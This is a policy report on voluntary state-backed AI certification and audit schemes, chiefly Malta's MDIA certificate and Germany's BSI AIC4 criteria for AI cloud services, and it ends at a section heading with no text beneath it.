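# Voluntary national AI certification schemes and what they tested

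## What an AI certificate is and what a state adds to it

An AI certificate is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that an AI system, or the process, company or person behind it, meets stated requirements. Such certificates are familiar in electrical safety and quality management. Since 2018, governments and public bodies in Malta, Germany, Singapore, South Korea, France, Denmark and Dubai have written, funded or run schemes that offer AI developers a certificate, an audit or a label, although no law requires anyone to apply. The same terms often mean different things in different schemes, so they need defining first.

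### Certificates, attestations, labels and self-assessments

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary issued jointly by two international standards bodies, provides the standard definitions. Its broadest term, attestation, means issuing a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements have been met. An attestation is called a declaration when the supplier makes it about its own product, and a certification when it comes from a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant the developer hires and controls counts as the developer.

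Auditors use "attestation" more narrowly, to mean a signed opinion on whether a company's description of its service and its internal controls meet given criteria. This opinion is not a state certificate, even if the state wrote the criteria. A label is a mark shown to buyers or the public. It may rest on certification, an audit or the supplier's word, and buyers can rarely tell which from the mark alone. For example, manufacturers put the European CE mark on low-risk products themselves, while riskier products need an outside check. Self-assessment is testing or checking by the developer, or by the organisation that deploys the system, without outside confirmation of the result.

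State bodies don't fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC class consumer-protection regulators as "second parties", who represent users, but have no term for a second party's attestation. People still call the result a certificate, and the distinction that matters to a buyer is whether anyone other than the developer examined the system.

The object of a certificate, meaning what was examined, can be a system (a program that sorts job applications), a development process (how a company collects data, tests and releases), an organisation, or a person, such as an engineer who has passed an exam. A certificate for one of these is only limited evidence about the others. A careful company can release a poor system, and a good result for one system is little evidence about the company's next one. The scope of a certificate is the exact system, version, use or organisation it covers.

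Assessors also use two different methods. In a technical test, they measure how the running system performs, such as its error rate on altered inputs. In a process check, they inspect documents and procedures, for example to see whether a risk assessment exists. Either can be thorough or superficial, but only a technical test produces direct evidence of how the system behaves.

### From scheme owner to applicant

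A scheme's owner writes the rules and decides who may assess against them. The owner can be a government authority, a trade association or an assessor, and need not run the scheme from day to day. An accreditation body checks that assessors are competent and impartial. The assessor examines the applicant's system or company, and a certifier, often the same organisation, issues the certificate. ISO/IEC also provide for surveillance, which means repeating the assessment to keep the certificate valid, and for suspending or withdrawing the certificate if the system or company no longer meets the requirements.

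Usually, the applicant pays the assessor and the assessor pays the accreditation body. The buyer who relies on the certificate pays neither, and so has no say in how thoroughly the assessor checks. An assessor who fails too many applicants may lose them to a more lenient competitor, and accreditation exists partly to limit that pressure. The conflict of interest is worse where one organisation fills several roles. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) cites the plans for a Danish label, under which a single body funded by certification fees would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits.

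### How an auditor's opinion works

Audit-based schemes usually borrow their method from accountancy. ISAE 3000 is the international standard that auditors follow when they give assurance on something other than past financial statements. It governs how they plan the work, gather evidence and word the opinion. It contains no requirements for AI or cloud services, so auditors need a separate catalogue of criteria. Rödl, a German audit and advisory firm, describes using ISAE 3000 with C5, the criteria for secure cloud computing from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

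These audits come in two types. Suppose a cloud company has a rule that two engineers must approve every update to a model. A Type 1 auditor judges whether that control is suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 auditor also checks a sample of the updates made over the following months for both approvals. In *C5 Type 2 attestation report now available with 141 services in scope*, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services announced an independent auditor's report on the twelve months to 30 September 2021.

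Type 2 is the stronger evidence, since a rule that nobody follows can pass Type 1. Neither type measures how often a model errs unless the criteria require it, so an auditor can properly sign a clean Type 2 opinion on a company that follows all its procedures but ships a mediocre model.

### Why a certificate might reward good developers

Certificates have an economic rationale because buyers cannot observe some qualities of an AI system. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Credence attributes, such as bias, can be detected only with more observations than a single customer can make. Potemkin attributes, such as whether the developer tested the system properly before release, cannot be detected from outside, however long one watches. Broadly, technical tests suit credence attributes, while process checks suit Potemkin attributes.

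George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons" explains why hidden quality harms good sellers. Suppose half of all AI systems are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth 40. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay about 70. If a good system costs 80 to build, its developer loses 10 on each sale and leaves the market. Buyers then expect only bad systems and pay 40.

Now add a certificate that costs 10 and lets its holder charge 100. The good developer clears 10 and stays. (Had the certificate cost 25, the good developer would have stayed out.) The developer of a bad system stands to gain 60 by passing. If its chance of passing is *q* and failing costs it a further amount *F* in reputation or lost customers, applying is worth

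60*q* − 10 − (1 − *q*)*F*.

If failing costs nothing, a bad developer should apply whenever *q* exceeds one in six. Suppose all the bad developers apply and half of them pass. Certified systems are then worth only 80 on average, so buyers pay only 80, and the good developer, who has spent 90, leaves after all. If failing costs 50, a bad developer with the same odds would lose 5 on average by applying, so it stays away.

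The conditions that Cihon and colleagues draw from management research closely match these terms. Assessors should repeat the assessment, and they should be qualified, independent and use their own evidence as well as the applicant's documents. Both conditions lower *q*. The assessment should not be so burdensome that good applicants stay away, and failing it should have serious consequences, so customers must know enough to penalise a failure. Applicants should also build the values behind the criteria into their own strategy, a condition the arithmetic does not cover, because firms that do so are more likely to change their practices as well as their paperwork.

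A certificate can be accurate even when its criteria don't serve the scheme's goal. In their paper, Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a particular dataset because it represents demographic groups well. Once better datasets appear, complying with the rule holds systems back. They therefore rate schemes on whether the certificate matches the facts and, separately, on whether the criteria serve the scheme's goal. They assessed seven early programmes and proposals on both scales and on feasibility.

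| What is certified, and by whom | Programmes | Feasibility | Certificate matches the facts | Criteria serve the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, by the developer | European Commission proposal (low-risk uses) | High | Low | Medium |
| AI systems, by a third party | European Commission proposal (high-risk uses), IEEE, Malta, Australian proposal | Medium | High | Medium |
| Individuals, by a third party | Queen's University (Canada), Finland's *Elements of AI* course | Medium | Low | Low |
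| Organisations, by a third party | Australian proposal, Danish label | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings deserve less weight than their presentation in a table suggests. They are the researchers' own judgements, based on public documents and three interviews, and outside certification of systems is rated "high" in the table but only "medium" in the accompanying text. More importantly, there was almost no practice to judge, so the paper is best read as a set of predictions about designs. Of the seven, only the Finnish course had a record of use. The others were proposals, were still under development, or had opened without a participant.

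Evidence from older fields is firmer, though indirect. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were more likely to have the required practices in place, and companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and some studies found that richer firms adopt such standards more substantively, so part of the difference may come from which firms apply. Cihon and colleagues also found that none of the seven programmes certified the development process as such. ISO/IEC 42001, a later standard for AI management systems, partly fills that gap.

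### What a state can add

Private bodies can run all of this without a government. A state that backs a voluntary scheme can influence it in several ways, and the formula above helps to show the effect of each.

A statute can set up a regulator that accredits assessors and withdraws certificates, as in Malta. Such a regulator affects *q* if it has the expertise, and *F* if withdrawal is public. Public funding can pay for test tools or applicants' fees. A procurement preference for certified systems raises the reward for passing. Both the Maltese scheme and the Australian proposal counted on government buyers for part of their demand. Cihon and colleagues add tax credits and liability law, under which a developer that certifies falsely may have to pay for the harm.

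Subsidies and procurement preferences make applying more attractive to good and bad developers alike. Only a more accurate assessment or more serious consequences for failing can separate the two, so a state that increases the reward without improving the test may attract weaker applicants.

A state can also write the criteria and leave the auditing to the market. The clearest example is BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, which is voluntary to use. BSI neither selects the auditors nor receives their reports. Common criteria make one audit comparable with another, and they can later acquire legal force. Rödl (2025) reports that in Germany a Type 1 attestation against C5 was enough for health data in the cloud until 30 June 2025, and that providers have needed Type 2 since then, with a limited transitional route for those not yet ready.

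### How the EU's mandatory assessment differs

The European Union's AI Act makes assessment a legal condition of selling or using "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding on loans, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

A mandatory assessment does not always involve an outside assessor, however. Under the rules set out in the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems for most of the listed high-risk uses check their own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. AI inside regulated products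 follows the procedure for that product. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. A voluntary scheme with an independent assessor can thus involve more outside scrutiny than the law requires.

None of these assessments is due yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers moved the dates because the technical standards and national authorities were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in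 April and August 2025 and had by then published one of the standards, on quality management. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, including frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed their developers to a code of practice instead.

### Five questions for any scheme

Several governments ran voluntary schemes years before the mandatory one takes effect, and their record is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. Readers need to know five things about a scheme to judge it.

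- What did the assessor examine: a running system, a set of documents, a company? And which version, for which use?
- Who did the examining, who chose them and who paid them?
- What was the pass threshold, the fixed result that a system must reach? A scheme may have none, and require only that the applicant has measured something and written it down.
- How long does the certificate last, and does anyone look again when the system changes?
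- What was the uptake, meaning how many systems or organisations completed the scheme?

Uptake is the easiest figure to inflate, because it can include people who joined a pilot or downloaded a tool but never completed the scheme. To pass the Finnish course, for example, students had to complete 90% of the exercises and score at least 50% on those they attempted, but the figure Cihon and colleagues give, over 500,000 people, counts those who signed up.

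## Malta: certifying a system against its own description

In October 2019 Malta announced a national certificate for AI systems. It built the scheme on a law written for blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a regulator that had opened the year before, would certify that a system matched its developer's description of it. No AI system is known to have received this certificate, and the MDIA has since moved to a different framework.

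### From blockchain to AI

The Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act of 2018 created the legal category of an "innovative technology arrangement", or ITA. The category at first covered blockchain software and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically once its conditions are met. Users often trust such software with money although they cannot inspect it. The certificate was meant to assure them that the software was, in the words of MaltaToday's *DELTA Summit*, "certifiably doing what it says on the box". That September, MDIA (2018) gave the public two weeks to comment on the first guidelines, a fee structure and changes to the Act.

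Developers could choose whether to apply, but another regulator could require the certificate from the businesses it supervised, as Chambers and Partners' *The Malta Digital Innovation Authority bringing sanity to the Blockchain Island frenzy* points out. The obvious candidate to do this was the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), which licenses crypto businesses.

The MDIA published its draft rules for AI on 3 October 2019. Its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) called the plan the "world's first national AI certification programme" and said it was meant to support Malta's AI strategy and put the country's ethics framework for AI into practice. The draft covered nearly any software that learns or reasons from data, including neural networks and expert systems, an older technique in which programmers write down a specialist's rules. Under the Act, the responsible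 minister could add technologies on the MDIA's recommendation, and Legal Notice 389 of 2020 extended the law to AI.

The blockchain origins still show in the draft. Applicants with an AI system had to explain how users could access "the network", and someone who held more than 25% of a system's tokens could count as a shareholder.

### The application and the audit

The draft divided the procedure into two stages. In the first, the applicant sent the MDIA a form, a business model, part of the fee and a "Blueprint" describing the system. The MDIA then checked whether the company's administrators and anyone with more than 25% of its shares were "fit and proper", a test of reputation that financial regulators also use. Applicants from abroad also needed a resident agent in Malta. If satisfied, the MDIA sent a Letter of Intent, which could list problems for the applicant to solve before certification.

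The second stage was the audit. The applicant hired a Systems Auditor from the MDIA's register, and the MDIA had to confirm that the auditor was competent to examine that system. The auditor then had three months to report. If the MDIA accepted the report and the applicant had dealt with the problems in the letter, the MDIA issued a two-year certificate and entered the system in a public register.

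Checking the auditor's competence for each job is stricter than ordinary accreditation, which covers an assessor's work in general. But the usual conflict of interest remained, because the applicant engaged the auditor "on a commercial basis", according to MDIA's *System Auditors*, a page listing the registered firms.

When the MDIA announced its fifth auditor, Fact Technologies, it said that audits must follow ISAE 3000, the assurance standard that auditors also use for cloud services in Germany. A system that had run for less than six months needed a Type 1 audit before certification and a Type 2 audit about six months after launch. One that had run for longer went straight to Type 2. Both then needed another Type 2 audit every year. A new system that launched as soon as it was certified would therefore need two more audits within the certificate's two-year life, about 6 and 18 months after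 launch.

The MDIA did little testing of its own. According to its summary of the Act, the MDIA judged the general requirements (legality, integrity, transparency, compliance and accountability) from documents, checks on the people involved and any software it could access as an ordinary user. It relied on the auditor for deeper checks.

### The Blueprint

The Blueprint has eight headings. The example below is for a lender that wants a certificate for a model predicting whether applicants will repay a personal loan. The questions paraphrase the MDIA's, and the right-hand column is invented.

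| Heading | What the applicant must explain | What the lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Why the system exists and whom it benefits | Predicts repayment, so that staff can decide on loans faster |
| Qualities | What lets it achieve its purposes, and how it fits the ethics framework | Gives each applicant a score with the main reasons for it |
| Aspects | What the certificate covers, the technical design and the security measures | Version 3 of the model and its database, but not the website or the staff's final decision |
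| Features | Data sources, size of the training set, algorithm, links to other systems | A decision-tree model trained on 200,000 past loans, with a link to a credit bureau |
| Attributes | Type of code, constraints, data quality checks | Closed-source code; no loans above €20,000; staff correct records with missing incomes |
| Failure modes | How the system detects errors and reacts to the unexpected | Passes an application to staff if key data is missing |
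| Verification | Accuracy, testing strategy, how anyone can confirm the results | Correct on 78% of 20,000 past loans kept out of training |
| Limitations | Known weaknesses, and any reason why nobody can intervene | Less reliable for self-employed applicants |

These answers set the scope of the certificate and most of the standard. The auditor gave an opinion on whether the system had the purposes, qualities, features and failure modes declared in the Blueprint, and whether it complied with the Act and the MDIA's guidelines. KPMG (2019), one of the registered auditors, described an audit in which several specialists review a system's code, security, governance, availability and incident handling. This goes beyond reading documents, but a code review does not measure how well a model predicts.

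### What counted as passing

In its guidelines, the MDIA required applicants to state the accuracy percentage of their results "if able to compute", but set no minimum.

In the loan example, if 80% of past borrowers repaid, a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is right 80% of the time. The lender's model, at 78%, is less accurate than that rule, but its Blueprint is still true if the auditor repeats the test and also gets 78%. If a rival declares 90% and reaches 85%, its Blueprint is false even though its model is more accurate than the lender's.

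The MDIA could still have refused the lender, because it also had to satisfy itself that a system was fit for its declared purpose. An official might have questioned whether a 78% model was fit, but this would have been a matter of judgement, with no published figure for the applicant or auditor to work towards.

The MDIA consulted at the same time on separate control objectives for AI auditors. These seem unlikely to contain a threshold, judging by its earlier control objectives for blockchain systems, which it based on five principles: security, processing integrity, availability, confidentiality and protection of personal data. Processing integrity is the closest of these to accuracy, but in auditing it normally means that a system handles its inputs completely and correctly, which a system that predicts poorly can also do.

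There is a reasonable case for certifying against a description. No single accuracy figure could suit loan scoring, medical imaging and a museum's chatbot, and a small regulator could hardly write a standard for each. The MDIA also required developers to disclose to users, in English, whatever they would rely on in the Blueprint. If the English text and the code conflicted, the English text prevailed. A buyer who read that a model was right 78% of the time could compare that figure with a rival's, and certification would have made the comparison reliable by catching developers who exaggerated.

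This works only for buyers who read the description and can evaluate it. Buyers who saw only the certificate would learn that the developer had described the system truthfully, but might easily assume that the state had judged the system to be good. The lender's customers are even worse off, because they don't choose the model.

The main external standard was the Malta Ethical AI Framework. Applicants had to explain how their business model took account of fairness, bias, explainability, social inclusion and the avoidance of coercion, and the MDIA could refuse a system that fell short. Applicants could also justify exceptions or argue that part of the framework didn't apply to them. Suppose that, among people who would repay, the lender's model approves 70% of those over 30 and 50% of those under 30. The lender would have to address this in its application, but the guidelines contain no limit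 on such a gap. Applicants also had to show how the system would comply with existing law, including on data protection and consumer rights.

### Controls on a system in use

Every certified system needed a Technical Administrator, a person or firm registered with the MDIA who could step in if the system caused a user a material loss or seriously broke the law. The developer had to build in a way for the administrator to deal with the cause and prevent a repeat. For the lender, this could be a switch that takes the model out of use and sends all applications to staff. If the administrator had no good reason for failing to act, the MDIA could intervene.

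The requirement makes more sense for AI than for blockchain, where it originated. Many blockchain programs cannot be changed once they are running, so the MDIA allowed itself to relax the rule where the technology justified it. The certificate then had to state the exception, and the developer had to disclose it in the terms of service.

Two other controls were the "forensic node", a store that logs what a system does as it runs so that investigators can later reconstruct events, and the "harness", software around a model that keeps its behaviour within set limits. The MDIA gave the harness as an example of how a developer could meet legal duties inside the system instead of through manual checks by staff. The lender might use one to block any score based on a data field that the law forbids.

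The rules on later changes were strict for a technology that developers update constantly. Material changes included alterations to the algorithms, data or training sets that the auditor had examined. A developer that altered audited software had to notify the MDIA within 30 days, have a registered auditor confirm that the last opinion still held, and have the Technical Administrator confirm that the system still qualified. On a strict reading, a lender that retrained its model every month would need both confirmations twelve times a year. The MDIA left decisions about software changes largely to the auditor, but a new Technical Administrator or major shareholder needed the MDIA's approval in advance.

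### Uptake

According to the Malta Employers' Association, the MDIA could recognise ITAs, Systems Auditors, Technical Administrators and resident agents. Only ITAs are systems, so the total number of "recognitions" would be a poor measure of uptake.

The sources checked for this report show no AI certificates from the MDIA, although it promised to list every certified system in a public register. *Recognitions*, the MDIA's overview of what it currently recognises, had no entry for ITA certification in August 2026, but still had entries for auditors and Technical Administrators. The MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* does not count certificates. The section on recognitions in its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 counts applications from technical experts and to a testing programme, but no certified systems. The contents lists of its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2019,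 2020 and 2021 show no chapter on certified systems, though a figure could appear elsewhere in those reports. Web searches for an announcement also found nothing.

**Blockchain certificates: none found.** The same documents and searches produced no certified blockchain system either.

The MDIA registered at least five systems auditors, of which only one, RNG Labs International, was still listed on its page by June 2026. BDO Malta was among the first, in May 2019, according to The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019). Fact Technologies was the fifth. In 2021 BDO Malta said it was the only firm from the first group whose status the MDIA had reconfirmed.

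This evidence does not prove that the MDIA never issued a certificate. One could have expired before the current pages went up, and there is especially little evidence for 2023 and 2024. But the certificate was meant to be seen, and a regulator with a world-first scheme would normally publicise the first system it certified.

The MDIA's finances also suggest little activity. It earned €108,500 from its own operations in 2021 and €20,000 in 2022, less than 1% of its revenue that year. Nearly all the rest came from the government. Since ITA applicants paid a fee at both stages, a busy scheme would probably have brought in more, but the accounts don't separate certification from other work.

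The National Audit Office's *Annual Audit Report Public Accounts 2020* (2021) covers the MDIA's premises, purchasing and pay, but does not give the number of certificates or auditors. The regulator was small, with 15 full-time employees at the end of 2020. The MDIA told the Office that private firms paid the specialists it needed about 40% more than it could. Staffing affects the quality of the scheme because a regulator that relies on outside auditors needs staff who can recognise a poor audit.

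Low demand is a likelier explanation for the missing certificates than strictness, since no record of rejected applicants has surfaced either. Applicants had to pay fees in two instalments, undergo repeated audits and pay for a Technical Administrator, all for a mark that few customers would have recognised. Crypto businesses had even less reason to apply. They had to commission a systems audit anyway to get a licence from the MFSA, as BDO Malta explains, but they did not need the certificate.

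### Why the MDIA changed the scheme

The MDIA's first remedy was to have other regulators require the certificate. In *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology*, an article on the business website MaltaCEOs, it recommended that each sector's regulator decide whether to make certification a condition of a licence. For blockchain in finance, for example, the MFSA would decide. The MDIA's stated reason was that it could judge whether a technology was dependable, but the MFSA was better placed to assess the risk of a particular business.

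Such a rule would have created demand immediately, but it would also have made a voluntary certificate compulsory for crypto businesses and done nothing for AI developers outside the licensed sectors.

In 2022 the MDIA began work on a broader replacement, the Technology Assurance Assessment Framework. According to its annual report for that year, it had made a strategic decision to widen certification beyond blockchain to other new technologies and to conventional ones. That reason is odd, because the MDIA had announced an AI certificate three years earlier. It suggests that, in practice, the MDIA still thought of its certificates as blockchain certificates.

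The new framework was technology-neutral, so one set of rules would cover any kind of software. Applicants would choose an assessment level, the technologies to include and the types of control to examine. They would then receive an acknowledgement or a certificate of information security and operational robustness. The MDIA wanted each assessment to suit the product and its risk. This flexibility makes applying easier but makes the mark harder to interpret, because two holders may have passed quite different assessments.

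The MDIA also wanted new legislation, arguing that technology changes so fast that amendments to an act were out of date by the time they passed. It also hoped to lower the barriers for new companies and to work "with" innovative businesses, where it had once seemed to work "against" them.

The new framework allowed schemes with much lower barriers to entry. An early one was Mind the Gap, the MDIA's cybersecurity scheme for online shops, which consisted of a questionnaire with about 50 questions. A business could complete it in a couple of hours and then publicise an acknowledgement from a national authority, which in this report's terms is a label based on self-assessment.

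The framework planned in 2022 appears to be the MDIA's current Technology Assessment Recognition Framework (TARF), which also offers graded levels and tailored assurance. *DLT*, an MDIA page on blockchain, describes TARF as a development of the voluntary scheme from 2018, and the 2025 annual report states that TARF has replaced that approach. No uptake figure for TARF has been found. The annual report covers TARF and the MDIA's "sandbox", a programme in which developers test a product under guidance, in the same section, but it gives numbers only for the sandbox. Ten applications were active there in 2025, and three participants left after completing their agreed milestones. The sandbox is for products still in development, so these three are not certified systems either.

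Meanwhile, the MDIA had begun funding AI. Its spending on AI rose from about €90,000 in 2021 to €3.1 million in 2022, when it launched six public-sector pilot projects in fields such as traffic, health and education.

### The MDIA under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has given the MDIA powers over AI that it lacked under the voluntary scheme. Legal Notice 226 of 2025 made it Malta's lead authority for the Act. It now supervises AI systems on the Maltese market and can penalise companies that break the rules. The data protection commissioner supervises systems used in law enforcement. The MDIA's annual report describes this early legislation as a way to prepare for new technologies and keep innovation within a clear legal framework. Its chairperson attributes the wider remit to the pace of technological change and the government's growing trust in the authority.

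As Malta's notifying authority, the MDIA now designates the outside assessors who may examine high-risk systems where the Act requires it, much as it once registered Systems Auditors. But these assessors will judge a system against requirements in EU law, so a developer can no longer pass by accurately describing a weak system.

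## Germany: the AIC4 audit catalogue for AI cloud services

BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* on 2 February 2021. It covers machine learning services that customers rent over the internet, such as speech recognition or a chatbot. Private auditors check services against the criteria, whereas Malta set up a regulator to certify AI systems.

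To show that it meets the criteria, a provider hires an auditor, who writes a report for the provider's customers. BSI notes that no procedure exists for certifying a provider against AIC4, so an audit results in an attestation rather than a certificate. Web searches found only two announced audits, both of the same chatbot software. BSI has since decided not to update the catalogue.

AIC4 was an early result of BSI's AI centre, which opened in 2019. BSI argued that auditors needed reliable criteria, methods and tools before they could examine AI systems, and made the centre responsible for coordinating that work.

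### What providers have to do

The criteria fall into seven areas and cover a service from development to daily operation. *Quo Vadis AI?*, a guide by PwC, which carries out AIC4 audits, summarises the aim of each area.

| Area | Aim |
|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Protect the service against attacks and interference |
| Performance and functionality | Run models that work and suit their task |
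| Reliability | Keep the service dependable and correct faults |
| Data quality | Use data that is good enough to rely on |
| Data management | Handle data properly |
| Explainability | Make the model's decisions explainable |
| Bias | Avoid unwanted distortion |

These aims are too broad to audit directly, so BSI breaks them down into numbered criteria. An insurer might, for example, use a chatbot to sort messages, and it should send "water is coming through my ceiling" to the claims team. An auditor could reasonably accept the evidence described below for such a service, but BSI does not prescribe it.

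In criterion SR-02, BSI requires providers to include AI-specific attacks in their risk management. According to PwC, the provider looks for possible attacks, assesses each one in detail, chooses countermeasures and tests whether they work, then repeats the process at intervals because attackers find new methods. *Explainable AI*, a guide from Cognigy, which makes customer-service chatbots and has been through an AIC4 audit, describes threats such as users deliberately giving misleading feedback to a chatbot that learns from its conversations, or an insider tampering with the training data. For the insurer's chatbot, an auditor could accept a dated list of threats, a countermeasure for each (such as having a member of staff approve every new training example) and the results of a trial in which colleagues tried to get false examples past that check.

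Criterion DM-02 covers access to data. The auditor would check who may change the chatbot's training messages and who approved their access. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor could also check whether people who left the company during the year lost their access. PwC adds that providers must track where their data comes from and judge whether outside sources are credible.

For data quality, providers must keep training data separate from test data. A chatbot tested on messages it was trained on will look more accurate than it is. Suitable evidence would be a record showing that no test messages appeared in training, along with spot checks of the labels people gave those messages.

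Under the explainability criteria, EX-01 and EX-02, the provider first analyses whether anyone needs an explanation of the model's output, and acts only if someone does. Our chatbot's provider might decide that the insurer's staff should see which words led to a message being sent to claims. The auditor could then accept the written analysis, the feature and a note on its limits as evidence. Another provider might conclude that nobody needs an explanation. BSI acknowledges that these criteria depend largely on the provider's decisions, so it wants the audit report to set out the need for explanation, the measures taken and their limits.

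AIC4's bias criteria consider bias only where it affects information security, because BSI has no mandate to rule on ethical questions. They would probably cover a face-recognition login that accepts impostors more often from one ethnic group, since the error lets intruders in, but probably not a chatbot that gives worse answers to customers with foreign names. Buyers could easily miss this distinction. *Trustworthy chatbots for customer dialog*, an article from Deutsche Telekom's cloud business, T Cloud Public, about its own audited chatbots, lists "freedom from bias" among the focuses of AIC4. An AIC4 audit also does not establish whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

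### Who tests the model and who sets the limit

The provider runs the attacks and measurements. The auditor checks that the provider did so, acted on the results and described them accurately. AIC4 requires technical tests, but the audit mainly checks the provider's process. An auditor may repeat a test, but BSI's explanation of the criteria does not require the auditor to attack the model independently.

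Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing, argues that auditors need not wait for clearer standards before using adversarial testing, which means feeding a model inputs designed to make it fail. These tests would give auditors first-hand evidence of how a system behaves, but a traditional audit team may lack the skills to run them.

Providers must analyse the consequences of a lack of robustness, take safeguards, and tell customers the type, extent and limits of the service's robustness. BSI sets no maximum error rate and says the extent to which robustness can be audited is an open research question.

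Because providers set their own limits, a less ambitious provider can get a cleaner report. Suppose the chatbot's provider adds typing errors to 1,000 messages, and the share that goes to the wrong team rises from 6% to 14%. If the provider had set a limit of 15%, its control has worked and the auditor has no objection. If it had set a limit of 10%, the same chatbot would have missed its target, and the provider would have to improve it or explain the failure.

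This resembles Malta's method of checking a system against its own description, but BSI is much more open about what it leaves to the buyer. It warns that having a report does not show that a service is robust, accurate or explainable enough for a particular use. Customers have to read the report, decide whether the service suits their use, and bear the remaining risk. BSI also tells them that a report's usefulness depends on how qualified and independent the auditor is.

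According to Cognigy, providers usually go through a readiness assessment with their auditing partner before the audit itself. This lets them correct gaps early, but it also makes an adverse report unlikely. It also raises a concern about independence, because an auditor who has helped a client prepare may be reluctant to fault the result.

### C5 and the contents of a report

AIC4 extends C5, BSI's general cloud security catalogue. BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), the first revision of a 2016 text, has 17 areas, including staff, buildings, encryption, security incidents and requests from state investigators. AIC4 leaves these out and adds only what is specific to AI. For example, C5 already requires systematic risk management, so SR-02 adds only the attacks on AI. A provider that met AIC4 alone might guard its training data carefully but leave its servers unpatched,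 so BSI advises customers to ask for both reports.

Sources differ on how strictly AIC4 depends on C5. BSI says a provider could, in principle, combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue for cloud services instead. KPMG, which offers these audits, requires a valid C5 attestation first. A Telekom product manager quoted by T Cloud Public says the AI must run on infrastructure that complies with C5. In practice, a small AI company has to pay for a C5 audit, rent from a host that has had one, or both, before it can start on AIC4.

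In a C5 audit, the auditor usually examines the provider's own statement about its service and controls. BSI's rules treat false or missing information as a material error if customers need it to judge the service's security, and they treat misleading generalisations the same way. Customers who obtain the audit report also learn which safeguards they have to provide themselves. An AIC4 report should add the provider's analysis of attacks, robustness and explainability, with the limits of each.

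The public sees very little of this. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026), a typical notice from a German cloud company, gives the name of the service, the auditor, the date of the audit report, the type and the audit standard, and states that the attestation is unrestricted. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers have to sign in to a portal to get its C5 report. If the report includes the figure, an insurer could find out whether its chatbot misdirects 6% or 14% of misspelled messages, but the people who write to the insurer could not.

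### The case for AIC4

BSI's main argument is that a company renting an AI service has to assess its own risks but cannot see what the provider has done to protect the service. The European Union's ALTAI, a self-assessment list of questions about trustworthy AI, does not solve this problem, because a company using someone else's chatbot could hardly answer the security questions reliably. An AIC4 report gives the company a basis for answering them.

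The reasons for leaving the audits to private firms go back to C5 and apply at least as well to AI. In the foreword to the 2020 edition, BSI's president wrote that cloud systems differ too much to prescribe individual measures, but people can agree on goals. He added that a national authority would struggle to audit global services alone, while auditors already work internationally.

PwC also said that the proposed EU AI Act stated many duties briefly and gave little guidance on how to fulfil them. AIC4 translates similar duties into processes that a company can set up and check, even if it does not sell cloud services. Only 8% of German companies were using AI in 2021. PwC thought a lack of trust was one of the main reasons, and expected standards and audits to help, as they had in cloud computing.

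PwC and KPMG earn money from such audits, but the argument about the information gap does not depend on their claims, because a customer with a competent report clearly knows more than one without. The argument about trust is weaker, since it implies that buyers would want the reports, and there is little sign that they did.

### Two announced audits

The first announced audit covers Cognigy's platform, Cognigy.AI, which the company calls one of the first in the world to complete an AIC4 audit. The second covers a Telekom chatbot service that runs on Cognigy.AI. The table also lists three C5 attestations, for centron, AWS and Arvato Systems, a German IT company.

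| Provider | Service | Criteria | Auditor | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognigy | Cognigy.AI | AIC4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Deutsche Telekom | Conversational AI with Cognigy | AIC4 | PwC | June, year not stated | Not stated |
| centron | ccloud³ / Managed Cloud | C5 | ADVANTA | 12 June 2026 | Type 1 |
| Arvato Systems | Virtual Private Cloud | C5 | HLB Stückmann | Not stated | Type 2 |
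| AWS | 183 services | C5 | Not named | Year to 30 September 2025 | Type 2 |

Neither AIC4 announcement specifies whether the audit was Type 1 or Type 2. Telekom said it would have the audit repeated regularly, but no announcement of a repeat has been found.

The actual number of AIC4 audits may be higher. Auditors do not report them to BSI, so no official list exists, and a provider can show a report to customers without telling anyone else. Cognigy wrote that many more companies were going through the process, but it named only Telekom. Providers commission these reports largely to win customers, so it seems unlikely that many have gone unpublicized.

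The announcements also make BSI's role unclear. Telekom's article credits "the BSI report" with confirming that the chatbots are secure, although PwC carried out the audit. init['s *Cloud-Sicherheit*]], a press release from a Berlin IT company, similarly presents the company's C5 attestation as coming from BSI. Providers can thus benefit from the authority of a state agency that has never examined their service.

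### Why C5 spread and AIC4 did not

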